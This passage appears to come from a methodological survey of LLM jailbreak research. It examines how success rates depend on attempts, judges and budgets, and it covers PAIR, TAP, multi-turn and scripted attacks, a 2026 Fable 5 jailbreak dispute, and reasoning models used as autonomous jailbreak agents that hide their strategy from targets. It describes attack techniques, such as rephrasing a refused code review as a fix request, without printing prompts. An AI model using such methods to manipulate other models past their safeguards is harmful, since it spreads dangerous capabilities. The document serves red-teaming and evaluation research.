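| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
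| 0.1% | 0.1% | 5% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 92% | over 99.9% |

Chouldechova and colleagues call the first kind of rate "one-shot" and the second "Top-1", and they warn that other papers use "Top-1" to mean different things. A fairer test of GCG would have graded 392 of the 500 strings it produced during its search and counted the attack as successful if any of those 392 worked.

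They then tested how much the settings themselves mattered by drawing 49 responses to each of 100 requests under each of the 49 settings. The one-shot rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the target's choice of words is). The rate of at least one success in 49 responses rose steadily with temperature.

The two results are compatible because an average success rate doesn't show how successes are spread across requests. If the target always answers 20 of the 100 requests and never answers the other 80, the success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If every request instead has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, the one-shot rate is still 20%, but practically every request succeeds within 49 attempts. Higher temperatures moved Llama 2 part of the way from the first case towards the second. They lowered the chance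 of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which makes those requests likely to succeed given enough attempts.

### Simple repetition as a baseline

Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. They gave each method about 50 attempts per request but sent the unmodified requests only once, so the study has no baseline for what repetition alone would achieve. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models they tested, the unmodified requests succeeded 31% of the time.

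Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 requests from the same model at a high temperature. 83% of the requests got at least one response that counted as a success. The best method in the original study had scored 88%, plus or minus four points, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge, and although they expect the two judges to mostly agree, they don't present the 83% and the 88% as directly comparable. A bigger problem is that many of the requests aren't harmful, and some in the adult-content category ask for ordinary consumer information. In the political category, Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one request in ten, with seven borderline and two clearly allowed. A model that answers a harmless request on the third try hasn't meaningfully failed,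 so the 83% overstates what repetition would achieve on dangerous requests.

The repetition baseline's success rate was about twenty times PAIR's 4% against the same Llama 2 model, but the two rates aren't directly comparable. Chao and colleagues ran their targets at temperature zero, where resending a prompt gains the attacker almost nothing, and they used different goals and a stricter judge. The baseline does establish that a success rate over 50 attempts can be very high without any skill in writing prompts, so a paper that reports such a rate has to show how much its method adds.

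### Judges that err more on some targets

Suppose now that two experiments use the same goals, the same number of attempts and the same judge. The comparison can still mislead, because the judge may be better at grading one target than another. For one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected success rate as

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

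Here $\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR})$ is the attack success rate that the experiment would report on average, and $\alpha$ is the true probability of success. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks that the judge labels as jailbreaks, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it labels as jailbreaks. The first term is the contribution from correctly labelled jailbreaks, and the second is the contribution from mislabelled harmless responses.

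In their example, two systems are equally safe, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for both, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The reported success rates are nevertheless 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. Those figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on A, and a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on B:

$$0.76 \times 0.5 + 0.16 \times 0.5 = 0.46, \qquad 0.90 \times 0.5 + 0.30 \times 0.5 = 0.60$$

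The judge is lenient towards A and harsh towards B, but its overall accuracy does not show this. Researchers who know the judge's true and false positive rates for each target can calculate the actual success rate with $\alpha = (\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR})/(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})$, which gives 0.5 for both systems. To measure those rates, they need people to label a sample of responses from every target, and few jailbreak papers report doing so.

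False positives matter most when real successes are rare, as they are on recent commercial models. With Llama Guard's error rates from the PAIR paper and a true success probability of 5%, the formula gives an expected measured rate of about 9%, and roughly seven in ten recorded successes would be false. That share would be lower for a target that mostly refuses outright, since judges seldom label a flat refusal a success. Even so, a single-digit success rate from one judge deserves a human check, and Franco's rule that four of five judges must agree is a sensible precaution.

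Chouldechova and colleagues collect cases from other papers in which such errors probably changed the result. Two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses for compliance, which rarely happened with other models. In another comparison, a rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24% for Claude Haiku, while a judge built on ChatGPT gave 36% for Sonnet and 64% for Haiku, reversing which model appeared easier to break.

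The attack method can also bias a judge. Gibberish strings like those GCG produces may confuse the target into making up an answer, and common judges tend to count made-up answers as successes. An attack that writes fluent prompts, such as PAIR, might then score lower than GCG even if it obtained just as much real help.

### Refusals, empty answers and usable help

A yes-or-no verdict can't distinguish between three possible outcomes. The target can refuse, it can agree to help but produce something vague, invented or wrong, or it can give an answer that someone could use to do harm. Many experiments separate only refusals from the other two, because refusals are the easiest to recognise.

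Judges can count even empty answers as successes. In the study of Generation Exploitation, the judge accepted responses that consisted only of the target's internal markers for an unknown word or the end of a text, until the researchers filtered them out. Phrase-matching can also miss successful attacks. For one attack based on persuasion, a phrase-matching judge found no successes on any model, while another judge put the success rate as high as 43% on GPT models.

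Chao and colleagues had each target write 150 tokens, around a hundred words of English. A judge can tell from this whether a model has started to comply, but for many requests even a careful judge can't determine whether the complete answer would have been useful.

Usefulness also depends on what the attacker could get elsewhere. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks in cybersecurity, published in summer 2026, measures this as capability gain over existing tools. The gain is smaller if the jailbroken model gives a mix of good and bad answers that only an expert could tell apart. For example, a jailbroken model would have given an attacker a great deal if it had found Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021, before anyone else knew of it. The same output today would score zero, because every scanner already detects the flaw.

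By this measure, the harm in a response depends on more than its text, so a judge that sees only the prompt and the response can't fully assess it. A standard list of test requests has the same weakness, because some of the answers may have become easy to find after the list was written.

### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A success rate also doesn't show how widely each jailbreak works. A narrow jailbreak gets a model to do one specific thing it should have declined, while a universal one works for a whole class of harmful behaviour. PAIR searches for a new prompt for each goal, so if it succeeds on 88 of 100 goals, it may have found 88 narrow jailbreaks, and the attacker has to search again for any new goal. A single template that worked on all 88 would have the same success rate but be far more dangerous, because anyone could copy it and immediately apply it to a new request.

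Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides the narrow kind further. The company uses classifiers, small AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests, and deliberately sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" leaves room for error. A minor jailbreak gets a request past the classifiers that is inside the margin, or sometimes in the ambiguous area just beyond it. A narrow harmful jailbreak elicits one behaviour that the classifiers are meant to stop, and a universal jailbreak elicits a wide range of such behaviours.

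Anthropic's draft scale adds up four scores: capability gain, breadth, how little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack, and how easily someone could obtain it. The last two scores separate kinds of effort that a query budget combines. A long search makes a jailbreak hard to discover, but once somebody publishes the prompt, the next user only has to run it. A prompt that seldom works twice, like many of those from Best-of-N, still takes everyone a lot of work to use.

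### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, two commercial models went offline because of a disagreement over how serious one jailbreak was. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon shared its report with administration officials on the evening of June 11. The next day, the Commerce Department placed both models under export controls that barred access by foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in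 real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same day, called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak". It described the flaws the model had found as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic said that thousands of hours of pre-release testing had found no universal jailbreak. The company objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry.

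The government's stated reason was broader than the jailbreak. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ordering the controls cited the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026, from Reuters). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter did not explain which military uses the models made possible. Export controls chief Jeffrey Kessler later told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026).

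Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises a post on X by David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump. Sacks described the jailbreak as a bypass of the guardrails between the consumer model and the unrestricted hacking abilities of Mythos. On that view, the jailbreak was almost certainly serious. Sacks also wrote that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

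Public accounts give no reason to think that the researchers used an automated refinement attack. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports a much simpler procedure, described by Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. The model refused to review some code for security problems but complied when the researchers asked it to fix the code. They then turned its output into test scripts by hand. Rewording a request after a refusal is refinement in the loosest sense, but the account mentions no attacker model, scoring or long search.

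Both sides accepted that Fable 5 had produced something its safeguards were meant to hold back, but they disagreed about what counts as success. The Amazon researchers succeeded if the criterion is getting past a block, but probably not if it is giving an attacker abilities that other tools don't offer. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same. This is the most specific public evidence on the question and it favours Anthropic's reading, but it comes from Anthropic itself, which wanted its product back on sale.

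The exploit code is harder to dismiss than the list of vulnerabilities, because Anthropic's own account of its safeguards lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block. Sacks was concerned with what the model could do without the guardrail, while Anthropic focused on what had actually got past it. Amazon's examples are also limited evidence about the technique, because establishing that a jailbreak is narrow requires trying it on many other tasks and failing.

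The government withdrew the controls on June 30. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick referred to "the diversion risks now presented" by the models but did not say how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for its models and report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the department kept the option of reimposing the controls.

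Before the models returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block an attacker who kept revising the request.

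## How much of the success comes from feedback

A high success rate alone doesn't show how much PAIR, TAP and similar attacks benefit from feedback. Their success is usually attributed to the attacker model learning from the target's responses, and Chao and colleagues write that PAIR "critically relies" on the exchange between the two models. This is plausible, since a refusal often gives a clue to what triggered it. But an attack that sends 90 prompts per goal also has 90 chances to succeed, and the repeated-sampling baseline on Llama 2 reached 83% without revising anything. The difference matters to defenders because less informative refusals should slow down attackers who depend on feedback, but if attackers mainly depend on the number of attempts, only limiting attempts will slow them down.

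### What a fair test needs

To measure the effect of feedback, researchers would run an attack twice with the same attacker model, goals, target, judge and query budget $B$. In one run, the attacker model reads the target's responses before writing its next prompt. In the other, it writes just as many prompts without seeing any responses. The effect of feedback is the difference in success rates:

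$$\Delta(B) = \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{feedback}}(B) - \mathrm{ASR}_{\text{no feedback}}(B)$$

The judge can still stop both runs at the first success.

An attacker model that is given neither its earlier prompts nor the target's responses may write almost the same prompt repeatedly. A useful extra run would therefore include the earlier prompts but hide the responses. If this run succeeds as often as the full attack, the history helped by making the prompts more varied, and the target's responses added nothing.

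The choice of target also matters, because feedback can have a large effect that barely changes the success rate. In the main experiments by Chao and colleagues, each stream had at most three prompts, so in a full search of 90 prompts the attacker model writes 30 before it has seen any response. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reading the responses doubles the chance of success for the later prompts in each stream:

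| Chance of success for a first prompt | 90 separate first prompts | 30 streams of three, with later chances doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 94% | 99% |
| 0.3% | 24% | 36% |

On the easier goal, both versions almost always succeed, so the success rate barely shows the benefit of feedback. The benefit would be easier to see in the number of queries or on a more resistant target.

Few published comparisons come close to this design. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a paper on multi-turn attacks, adjusts the single-turn attacks in its comparison so that every method sends the target roughly the same number of messages. This removes the advantage of extra attempts, but the methods still write their prompts in different ways, so the remaining gaps may not be due to feedback.

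### PAIR's ablations

An ablation removes or changes one part of a method to see how much that part contributes. Chao and colleagues ran several on PAIR, with the open model Mixtral as the attacker and Vicuna as the target.

In one experiment, Chao and colleagues let streams run to twelve prompts. Successes were most likely on the first or second prompt, and further prompts brought diminishing returns. In streams of more than 50 prompts, performance dropped because the attacker model got stuck in a loop. The researchers describe the first two prompts together, so it is unclear how many successes came on the first, before the attacker model had seen any of the target's responses.

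The success rate would fall from one prompt to the next even if feedback neither helped nor hurt, because easy goals succeed early and later prompts are mostly tried on hard ones. A falling rate therefore doesn't show that feedback soon stops helping. Suppose each prompt has a 50% chance of success on half of the goals and a 5% chance on the other half, and the attacker model never learns anything. The first prompt succeeds on 27.5% of goals, the second on 20.5% of those that are left, and the third on 14.8%. The rate falls by almost half although the attack has not become any worse. The same decline could also hide real learning, and detecting it would require comparing the third prompt of a stream with a fresh first prompt on the same goals.

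PAIR's attacker model writes a short assessment of earlier attempts along with each new prompt. In another ablation, Chao and colleagues dropped the instructions for this assessment. Success fell from 93% to 87%, and the average number of queries per success rose from 13.0 to 14.7. The attacker model still saw every response and score, so the test measures the value of reasoning about the feedback in writing, which is only part of the value of having it.

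Even that effect is uncertain, because the results for PAIR's standard version varied between experiments by about as much as they differed from those for the version without the assessment. With the same attacker model and target, the standard version scored 93% and averaged 13.0 queries per success in this test, but scored 88% and averaged 10.0 in the main results.

Removing the example prompts from the attacker model's instructions lowered success more, from 93% to 76%. The attacker model has those examples before its first query, so this part of PAIR's success came from knowledge people built in. TAP's ablation doesn't show how much feedback contributes either, because its attacker model read the target's responses in every version.

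The closest thing to a comparison on current models is Franco's finding that a single rewrite without feedback did almost as well as TAP against Fable 5.1. However, the two attacks also give their attacker models different instructions, and many replies were empty, which gave TAP less feedback to use.

### Five multi-turn attacks under the same conditions

In a multi-turn attack, feedback can shape the next message in the conversation as well as a retry of an earlier one. To find out which parts of such attacks produce their success, *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, May 2026) compared five of them: Crescendo, Chain of Attack, ActorBreaker, Foot-In-The-Door and XTeaming. The study used 159 harmful goals from HarmBench, a standard set of test requests, and four targets (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and two sizes of Llama 3).

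The original papers had given these attacks different budgets and judges, so Zhang and colleagues first measured how much those conditions mattered. They ran each attack roughly as its inventors had, allowing up to 50 exchanges with the target per goal. They then ran all five with at most ten exchanges, at most three retries per message and no restarts.

Some attacks succeeded much less often under the smaller budget. Chain of Attack's success rate fell from 81.1% to 45.9% on GPT-5, and ActorBreaker's fell from 64.8% to 30.8% on GPT-4o. Crescendo's hardly changed, and on GPT-4o it rose from 74.2% to 79.3%. A smaller budget shouldn't make an attack stronger, so this rise of about eight goals is probably chance, and it gives a rough idea of how much two runs of the same attack can differ.

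The choice of judge mattered even more. Zhang and colleagues regraded the attacks from the larger-budget runs and counted a success only if three different judges agreed. Foot-In-The-Door's success rate fell from 86.8% to 17.6% on GPT-4o, while Crescendo's fell only from 74.2% to 64.8%. The 17.6% probably understates how well Foot-In-The-Door works, because a lenient judge may have ended many of its searches at a response that the other judges rejected, when a stricter judge would have let the attack continue.

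Applying both controls changed the ranking:

| Attack | GPT-4o, original conditions | GPT-4o, small budget and three judges | GPT-5, original conditions | GPT-5, small budget and three judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5% | 44.7% | 81.1% | 11.3% |
| XTeaming | 87.9% | 59.8% | 56.6% | 25.2% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8% | 17.6% | 71.1% | 7.6% |
| Crescendo | 74.2% | 67.3% | 24.1% | 18.3% |
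| ActorBreaker | 64.8% | 19.5% | 35.2% | 10.7% |

Crescendo moved from fourth place to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5. Someone who had read only the original success rates would have picked out the wrong attack and tried to explain its success with the wrong causes.

The small budget, however, favours attacks that work quickly. With the larger budget and all three judges, XTeaming beat Crescendo on every target, by 72.6% to 64.8% on GPT-4o and 37.7% to 19.0% on GPT-5. Which attack is stronger depends on how many messages the attacker can send.

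### Which part of the attack matters

Zhang and colleagues then divided the attacks into four components besides the judge. The strategy is the general plan for the conversation, and prompt generation turns it into messages. Refinement rewrites a message that has failed, and flow control determines whether to continue, retry, start again or stop. Starting from Crescendo, they replaced one component at a time with its counterpart from another attack, keeping the budget, targets and judges fixed.

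Prompt generation explained most of the variation in success rate. Replacing Crescendo's generator with another attack's lowered the success rate substantially, while changing the refinement or flow control had moderate effects.

This is weaker evidence against feedback than it seems, because Zhang and colleagues use "refinement" more narrowly than most of the literature on PAIR and TAP. They count only the repair of a failed message as refinement. If the attacker model reads the conversation so far and then writes its next message, they count that as prompt generation, even though the target's responses influence the wording just as they do in PAIR.

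Crescendo and XTeaming generate messages this way, while the other three attacks plan theirs before the conversation starts. These two had the highest success rates on all four targets after controlling for budget and judges. Zhang and colleagues suggest that they may do better because they make better use of the target's replies. If so, part of the large effect of prompt generation comes from feedback.

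The study can't confirm that explanation. It has only two generators that read the target's replies and three that don't, and they also differ in their instructions and in how they develop a conversation, so swapping one for another doesn't isolate the effect of reading replies. Even the attacks with planned messages use some feedback, because they check the target's responses and can rewrite a message that fails. A cleaner experiment would have Crescendo's generator write all its messages in advance and keep everything else the same.

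Zhang and colleagues also compared repeated runs of Crescendo's generator, which always follows one general strategy, with runs of XTeaming's generator, which used a different strategy each time. The other components were the same. Crescendo's generator reached a high success rate within the first few runs, while XTeaming's improved more gradually to about the same level. Random differences between conversations had provided about as much useful variety as a deliberate set of plans. Both generators read the target's replies during each run, so the comparison tests the value of planning different approaches and gives little evidence about the value of feedback.

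### Five turns against one

The largest published gains from continuing a conversation are measured against a single attempt. In *AutoAdv*, Reddy, Zagula and Saban (2025) tested an attack in which the attacker model reads each refusal and sends a new message in the same conversation. The attack succeeded on 86% of goals against Llama 3.1 8B within five turns, compared with 35% in one turn. Reddy et al. attribute the improvement to the attacker's use of feedback and to the target's defences weakening over a long conversation.

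Going from one turn to five also gives the attacker five attempts. If every goal had a 35% chance of success on each independent attempt, five attempts without any feedback would succeed on

$$1-(1-0.35)^5 \approx 88\%$$

of goals, slightly more than AutoAdv achieved. Repetition adds less when goals differ in difficulty, so the right baseline lies somewhere between 35% and 88%. Feedback and the memory of the conversation may together explain the whole gain of 51 percentage points or none of it, and the experiment can't separate those two causes from each other.

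In a later paper with the same title, Reddy, Saban and Zagula (2025) improved the attack and reported 95% success on the same target within six turns. The advantage over a single turn was now only 24%, so the single-turn rate was about 71% if that means percentage points, or 77% if it means a relative increase. If all goals were equally hard, two or three independent attempts at either rate would reach about 95%. They also found that each additional turn helped substantially less than the one before, as one would expect if the easy goals succeeded first.

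AutoAdv, the later paper, includes ablations similar to PAIR's. Its method uses a record of what worked on earlier goals as a form of feedback. Turning that record off cut success from 95% to 89%, while removing the human-written examples instead cut it to 78%, a drop about three times as large. Each test used 100 goals, so the six-point drop could be partly chance, but the examples clearly helped.

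### Conversations written in advance

If adapting to the target were essential, conversations with fixed wording should work badly. Several studies have found that they can work well.

Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 successful jailbreak conversations written by human red-teamers and used simple rules to turn the attacker's messages in each into a single prompt. They compared three formats of this prompt with replaying the original messages one at a time. A response counted as a success if its harmfulness score passed a threshold set with the help of human ratings.

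| Target | Replayed as a conversation | Three single-prompt formats, lowest to highest | Best of the three for each conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5% | 68.2% to 85.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 88.5% | 83.2% to 88.6% | 95.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 86.8% to 88.8% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0% | 59.2% to 63.1% | 70.6% |

In every format, a single prompt did better than the conversation on Mistral 7B and worse on Llama 3 70B. The main claim, that single prompts outperform conversations, comes from the best-of-three column, where the single prompts get three chances and the conversation gets one. Ha and colleagues acknowledge that this column shows a best case and that a real attacker may not be able to try every format. The single prompts also did worse on a stricter measure. On GPT-4o mini, 31.7% of conversations drew a response with the highest possible harmfulness score,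 compared with at most 22.9% of the prompts in any one format.

These results show that an attack doesn't always need several turns. They are weaker evidence about feedback, because neither the replayed conversations nor the condensed prompts used any from the target under test. In the replayed conversations, the attacker's messages stayed the same whatever the target answered. But the red-teamers had read a model's replies when they originally wrote those messages, and the collection contains only conversations that had succeeded. Feedback had therefore already shaped the text that Ha and colleagues condensed, so their experiment is best understood as a case of transfer.

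*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar, larger test with 10,389 scripted conversations of two to six turns. Against Llama 3.1 8B, 68.2% of the scripts succeeded on a single trial, 91.3% within five trials and 93.8% within ten. The judge was a version of Llama Guard, whose verdicts on a sample of this target's responses agreed with human labels 93% of the time. Repeating fixed scripts thus added 23 percentage points in four extra trials, with no adaptation to the target. AutoAdv gained about as much on the same model by going from one turn to six.

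The judges' results differed much more on some other targets. Llama Guard counted 83.3% of the scripts as successes on a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, while a judge built on GPT-4o mini counted 26.6%.

Song and colleagues also found that scripts with more turns had a larger advantage over single prompts for the same goals. A different model had written the single prompts, so the number of turns may not be the only cause. But a long conversation could well help even an attacker who never reads the target's replies, because those replies stay in the target's context.

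Here too, feedback came in at an earlier stage. Song and colleagues tested the scripts on a group of models, kept those that worked, and used them to retrain the models that had written the scripts. Because the scripts have already been through several rounds of selection, an attacker needs no feedback to use them on a new target.

*SEMA* (2026) argues explicitly for leaving out the target's replies during the attack. Its attacker model writes all its messages before sending any to the target. If each message depended on the target's previous reply, the number of possible conversations would grow very quickly, and the model would have to learn to search among all of them during training. Fixing the messages in advance makes that search much simpler. Feedback may therefore make training harder for an attacker model that learns by trial and error, even if it would help a capable one during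 a particular attack.

### More informative feedback

Another way to test the claim is to vary how much information the attacker model gets from each response. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (Tan, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack whose judge rates each response on several separate qualities, whereas PAIR and TAP rely on one overall score. If feedback drives success, the more detailed ratings should make the attack succeed more often.

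All the methods used the same attacker model and had ten queries per goal, and judges that played no part in the search graded the results. On 100 harmful requests, averaged over five open models, the new attack succeeded 84.4% of the time, TAP 72.6% and PAIR 58.8%. On three commercial models, the averages were 54.3%, 48.0% and 21.0%, in the same order. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the hardest target, with success rates of 19%, 15% and 2%.

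The order of the results fits the claim, and because the query budgets were equal, extra queries can't explain it. But the new attack also has its own rules for changing its approach and restarting a stalled search, and such differences can have large effects by themselves. TAP and PAIR both use a single overall score as feedback, yet their success rates on the open models differ by 13.8 percentage points, more than the 11.8 points between the new attack and TAP.

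The more detailed ratings come from the target's responses, which the other attacker models could also read in full, so any benefit came from interpreting those responses better. That would be consistent with PAIR performing slightly worse when its attacker model stopped writing assessments. A direct test would replace the new attack's separate ratings with a single score and change nothing else.

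## Reasoning models as attackers

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. When a reasoning model acts as the attacker, it can go over the target's last reply in this private working, plan its next move, and send only the finished message. In PAIR and TAP, a separate judge supplied the scores, and a program managed the lines of attack and decided when to stop. A reasoning model can do much of this work by itself:

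$$Z \sim q_A(C), \qquad P \sim q_A(C,Z), \qquad R \sim q_T(C,P), \qquad C \leftarrow C + [P,R]$$

$C$ is the conversation so far and $Z$ is the attacker model's private reasoning. PAIR fed the judge's score $S$ back to the attacker model, but $S$ does not appear here because the attacker model assesses each reply itself. The target now sees $C$ too, since all the messages belong to one conversation, but it never sees $Z$.

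AI agents can also help attackers by writing attack algorithms instead of the jailbreak prompts themselves. In *Claudini* (2026), coding agents wrote new white-box algorithms that use the target's gradients.

### Four attackers and nine targets

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) reports the best-known test of reasoning models as attackers. Four reasoning models received written instructions that included a harmful request, and each then talked to a target for ten turns with no further supervision. The targets were GPT-4o, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1 70B, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 and Qwen3 30B.

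Hagendorff and colleagues generated 70 requests with Grok 3, ten in each of seven categories such as cybercrime and weapons, and checked them by hand. They made their own set because they had found too many redundant or nonsensical items in the standard test sets. The requests vary in seriousness, and a few ask for information found in hobby guides. Every attacker tried every request on every target, producing 2,520 conversations and 25,200 replies.

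Three models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) then rated each reply for harm from 0 to 5, and Hagendorff and colleagues averaged the ratings. They counted only a 5 as a success and reserved it for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. When they regraded some of the replies on a more lenient scale from another study, the share with the top score rose from 3.1% to 5.7%.

The judges agreed well on the scores overall but only moderately on exact ratings. Two judges were also targets, and one of these, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was also an attacker.

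| Attacker | Requests with a top score | Average score | Refusals among 6,300 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 1.85 | 1,236 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87.14% | 2.19 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.43% | 1.70 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.86% | 0.55 | 2,003 |

Results varied even more by target than by attacker. DeepSeek-V3 gave a top-scoring reply to 90% of the requests, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B to 71.43%, and GPT-4o to 61.43%. o4-mini did so for 34.29%, Llama 3.1 70B for 32.86%, and Claude 4 Sonnet for 2.86%, or two requests. Claude refused about half of the messages it received, and DeepSeek-V3 refused about 4%.

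### What the 97% counts

The study reports an overall success rate of 97.14%, which is the share of requests, not conversations, that succeeded. Of the 70 requests, 68 got a top-scoring reply in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. Each conversation had ten turns, so each request had 360 replies in which to succeed once.

The separate figures for attackers and targets combine attempts in the same way. As an attacker, DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one of nine targets on 90% of requests, and at least one of four attackers succeeded against the target DeepSeek-V3 on 90% of requests. The preprint's confidence intervals confirm this, because they are as wide as expected for 70 requests and much too wide for the 630 conversations each attacker held.

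The share of successful conversations must be far lower, and the published figures put limits on it. Claude 4 Sonnet gave top-scoring replies to only two requests, so DeepSeek-R1 failed in at least 68 of its 70 conversations with Claude. The same reasoning applied to the other targets shows that DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in at most about 60% of its conversations overall. For all four attackers together, the share is between 10% and 47%.

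The 97% figure is still relevant to someone who wants an answer and doesn't care which model provides it. A company that runs one of the nine targets would learn more from the figure for that target. Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) published the study in *Nature Communications*. Its abstract gives the same 97.14% "across all model combinations", a phrase that is easy to misread.

As a control, Hagendorff and colleagues sent each request directly to the targets, with no attacker model. The average harm score across targets was below 0.5. DeepSeek-V3 had the most top-scoring replies, with three out of 70 (4.28%).

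The control shows that the targets would rarely have answered these requests if asked once. It doesn't show how much the attackers' skill added to their persistence, because each target received every direct request once but gave 40 replies to the four attackers. If each reply from DeepSeek-V3 independently had a 4.28% chance of a top score, the chance of at least one in 40 would be

$$1-(1-0.0428)^{40} \approx 83\%$$

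which is not far below the 90% in the main experiment. Because requests differ in difficulty, plain repetition would probably have achieved much less than 83%, but a control with 40 direct attempts would have settled the matter at little cost.

### How the attackers failed

Qwen3 235B did badly mainly because it revealed its strategy to the target. Despite instructions to keep the strategy secret, it often explained its approach or listed the questions it was about to ask. It also confused its role and tried to prevent a jailbreak, which steered the conversation back to safe topics.

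The first of these failures also occurs in models that don't reason privately before answering. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-14B, an older model of this kind, before any training as an attacker. The model surrounds the prompt with commentary that reveals its purpose, and the target refuses. Qwen3 235B made the same mistake even though it could plan privately, which should make the mistake easier to avoid.

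DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash usually stopped before getting the most harmful material they could. Once a target had produced something harmful, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes identified the exchange as a jailbreak and refused on ethical grounds to continue, and at other times only summarised the target's output. Gemini 2.5 Flash often thanked the target and made no further requests. Grok 3 Mini kept requesting more detail.

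These differences hardly affect the success rates, because one top-scoring reply counts as a success, but they do affect the average scores. This is why Grok 3 Mini has the highest average although DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on more requests.

### Whether reasoning made the difference

Hagendorff and colleagues attribute their results to the attackers' ability to plan in text that the target can't see. They argue that this makes the complex set-ups of earlier attacks unnecessary. The preprint doesn't report giving the same instructions to a model that doesn't reason before answering, or to the same attackers with reasoning switched off, so it can't show whether reasoning is necessary. Reasoning isn't sufficient, since Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model too.

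*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a small pilot, suggests that the attacker doesn't always need to be a reasoning model. Its attacker was Llama 3.1 70B, a non-reasoning model, fine-tuned to write attacks. Like the attackers in the Hagendorff study, it saw the target's replies but no scores. It held 15 conversations of up to ten rounds with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and succeeded in four. This result doesn't show whether a reasoning model would have done better, because the requests, targets and grading all differ from those of Hagendorff and colleagues.

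It is also unclear how much the ten turns contributed to the attacks' success. Hagendorff and colleagues suspect that longer conversations would succeed more often, but they didn't vary the length. Their observations only weakly support this suspicion, since all the attackers except Grok 3 Mini reached their highest scores before the tenth turn, and high scores against the weaker targets often came within the first few turns.

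In Owiredu-Ashley's pilot, three of the four successes came in the first round, before the attacker had any reply to learn from, and the fourth came in the second. In the other conversations, the target model tended to settle into firm refusals by rounds six to ten. The pilot had only 15 conversations, so this pattern could easily be due to the particular requests used.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (2026) also suggests that a long exchange may not be the best use of an attacker's effort. It compares writing many separate prompts in parallel with two methods that refine prompts using the target's replies. With equal numbers of attacker queries or tokens, the parallel method did better for most attacker models, provided they followed instructions well.

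The benefit of continuing an attack over several turns seems to depend heavily on the target. Cisco's *proprietary problems*, a report on 15 commercial models, found that success rates on Gemini 3 Pro and the non-reasoning version of Grok 4.1 Fast were more than 54 percentage points higher for multi-turn attacks than for single prompts. On three of Amazon's Nova models, multi-turn attacks succeeded less often than single prompts.

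### How much people put into the instructions

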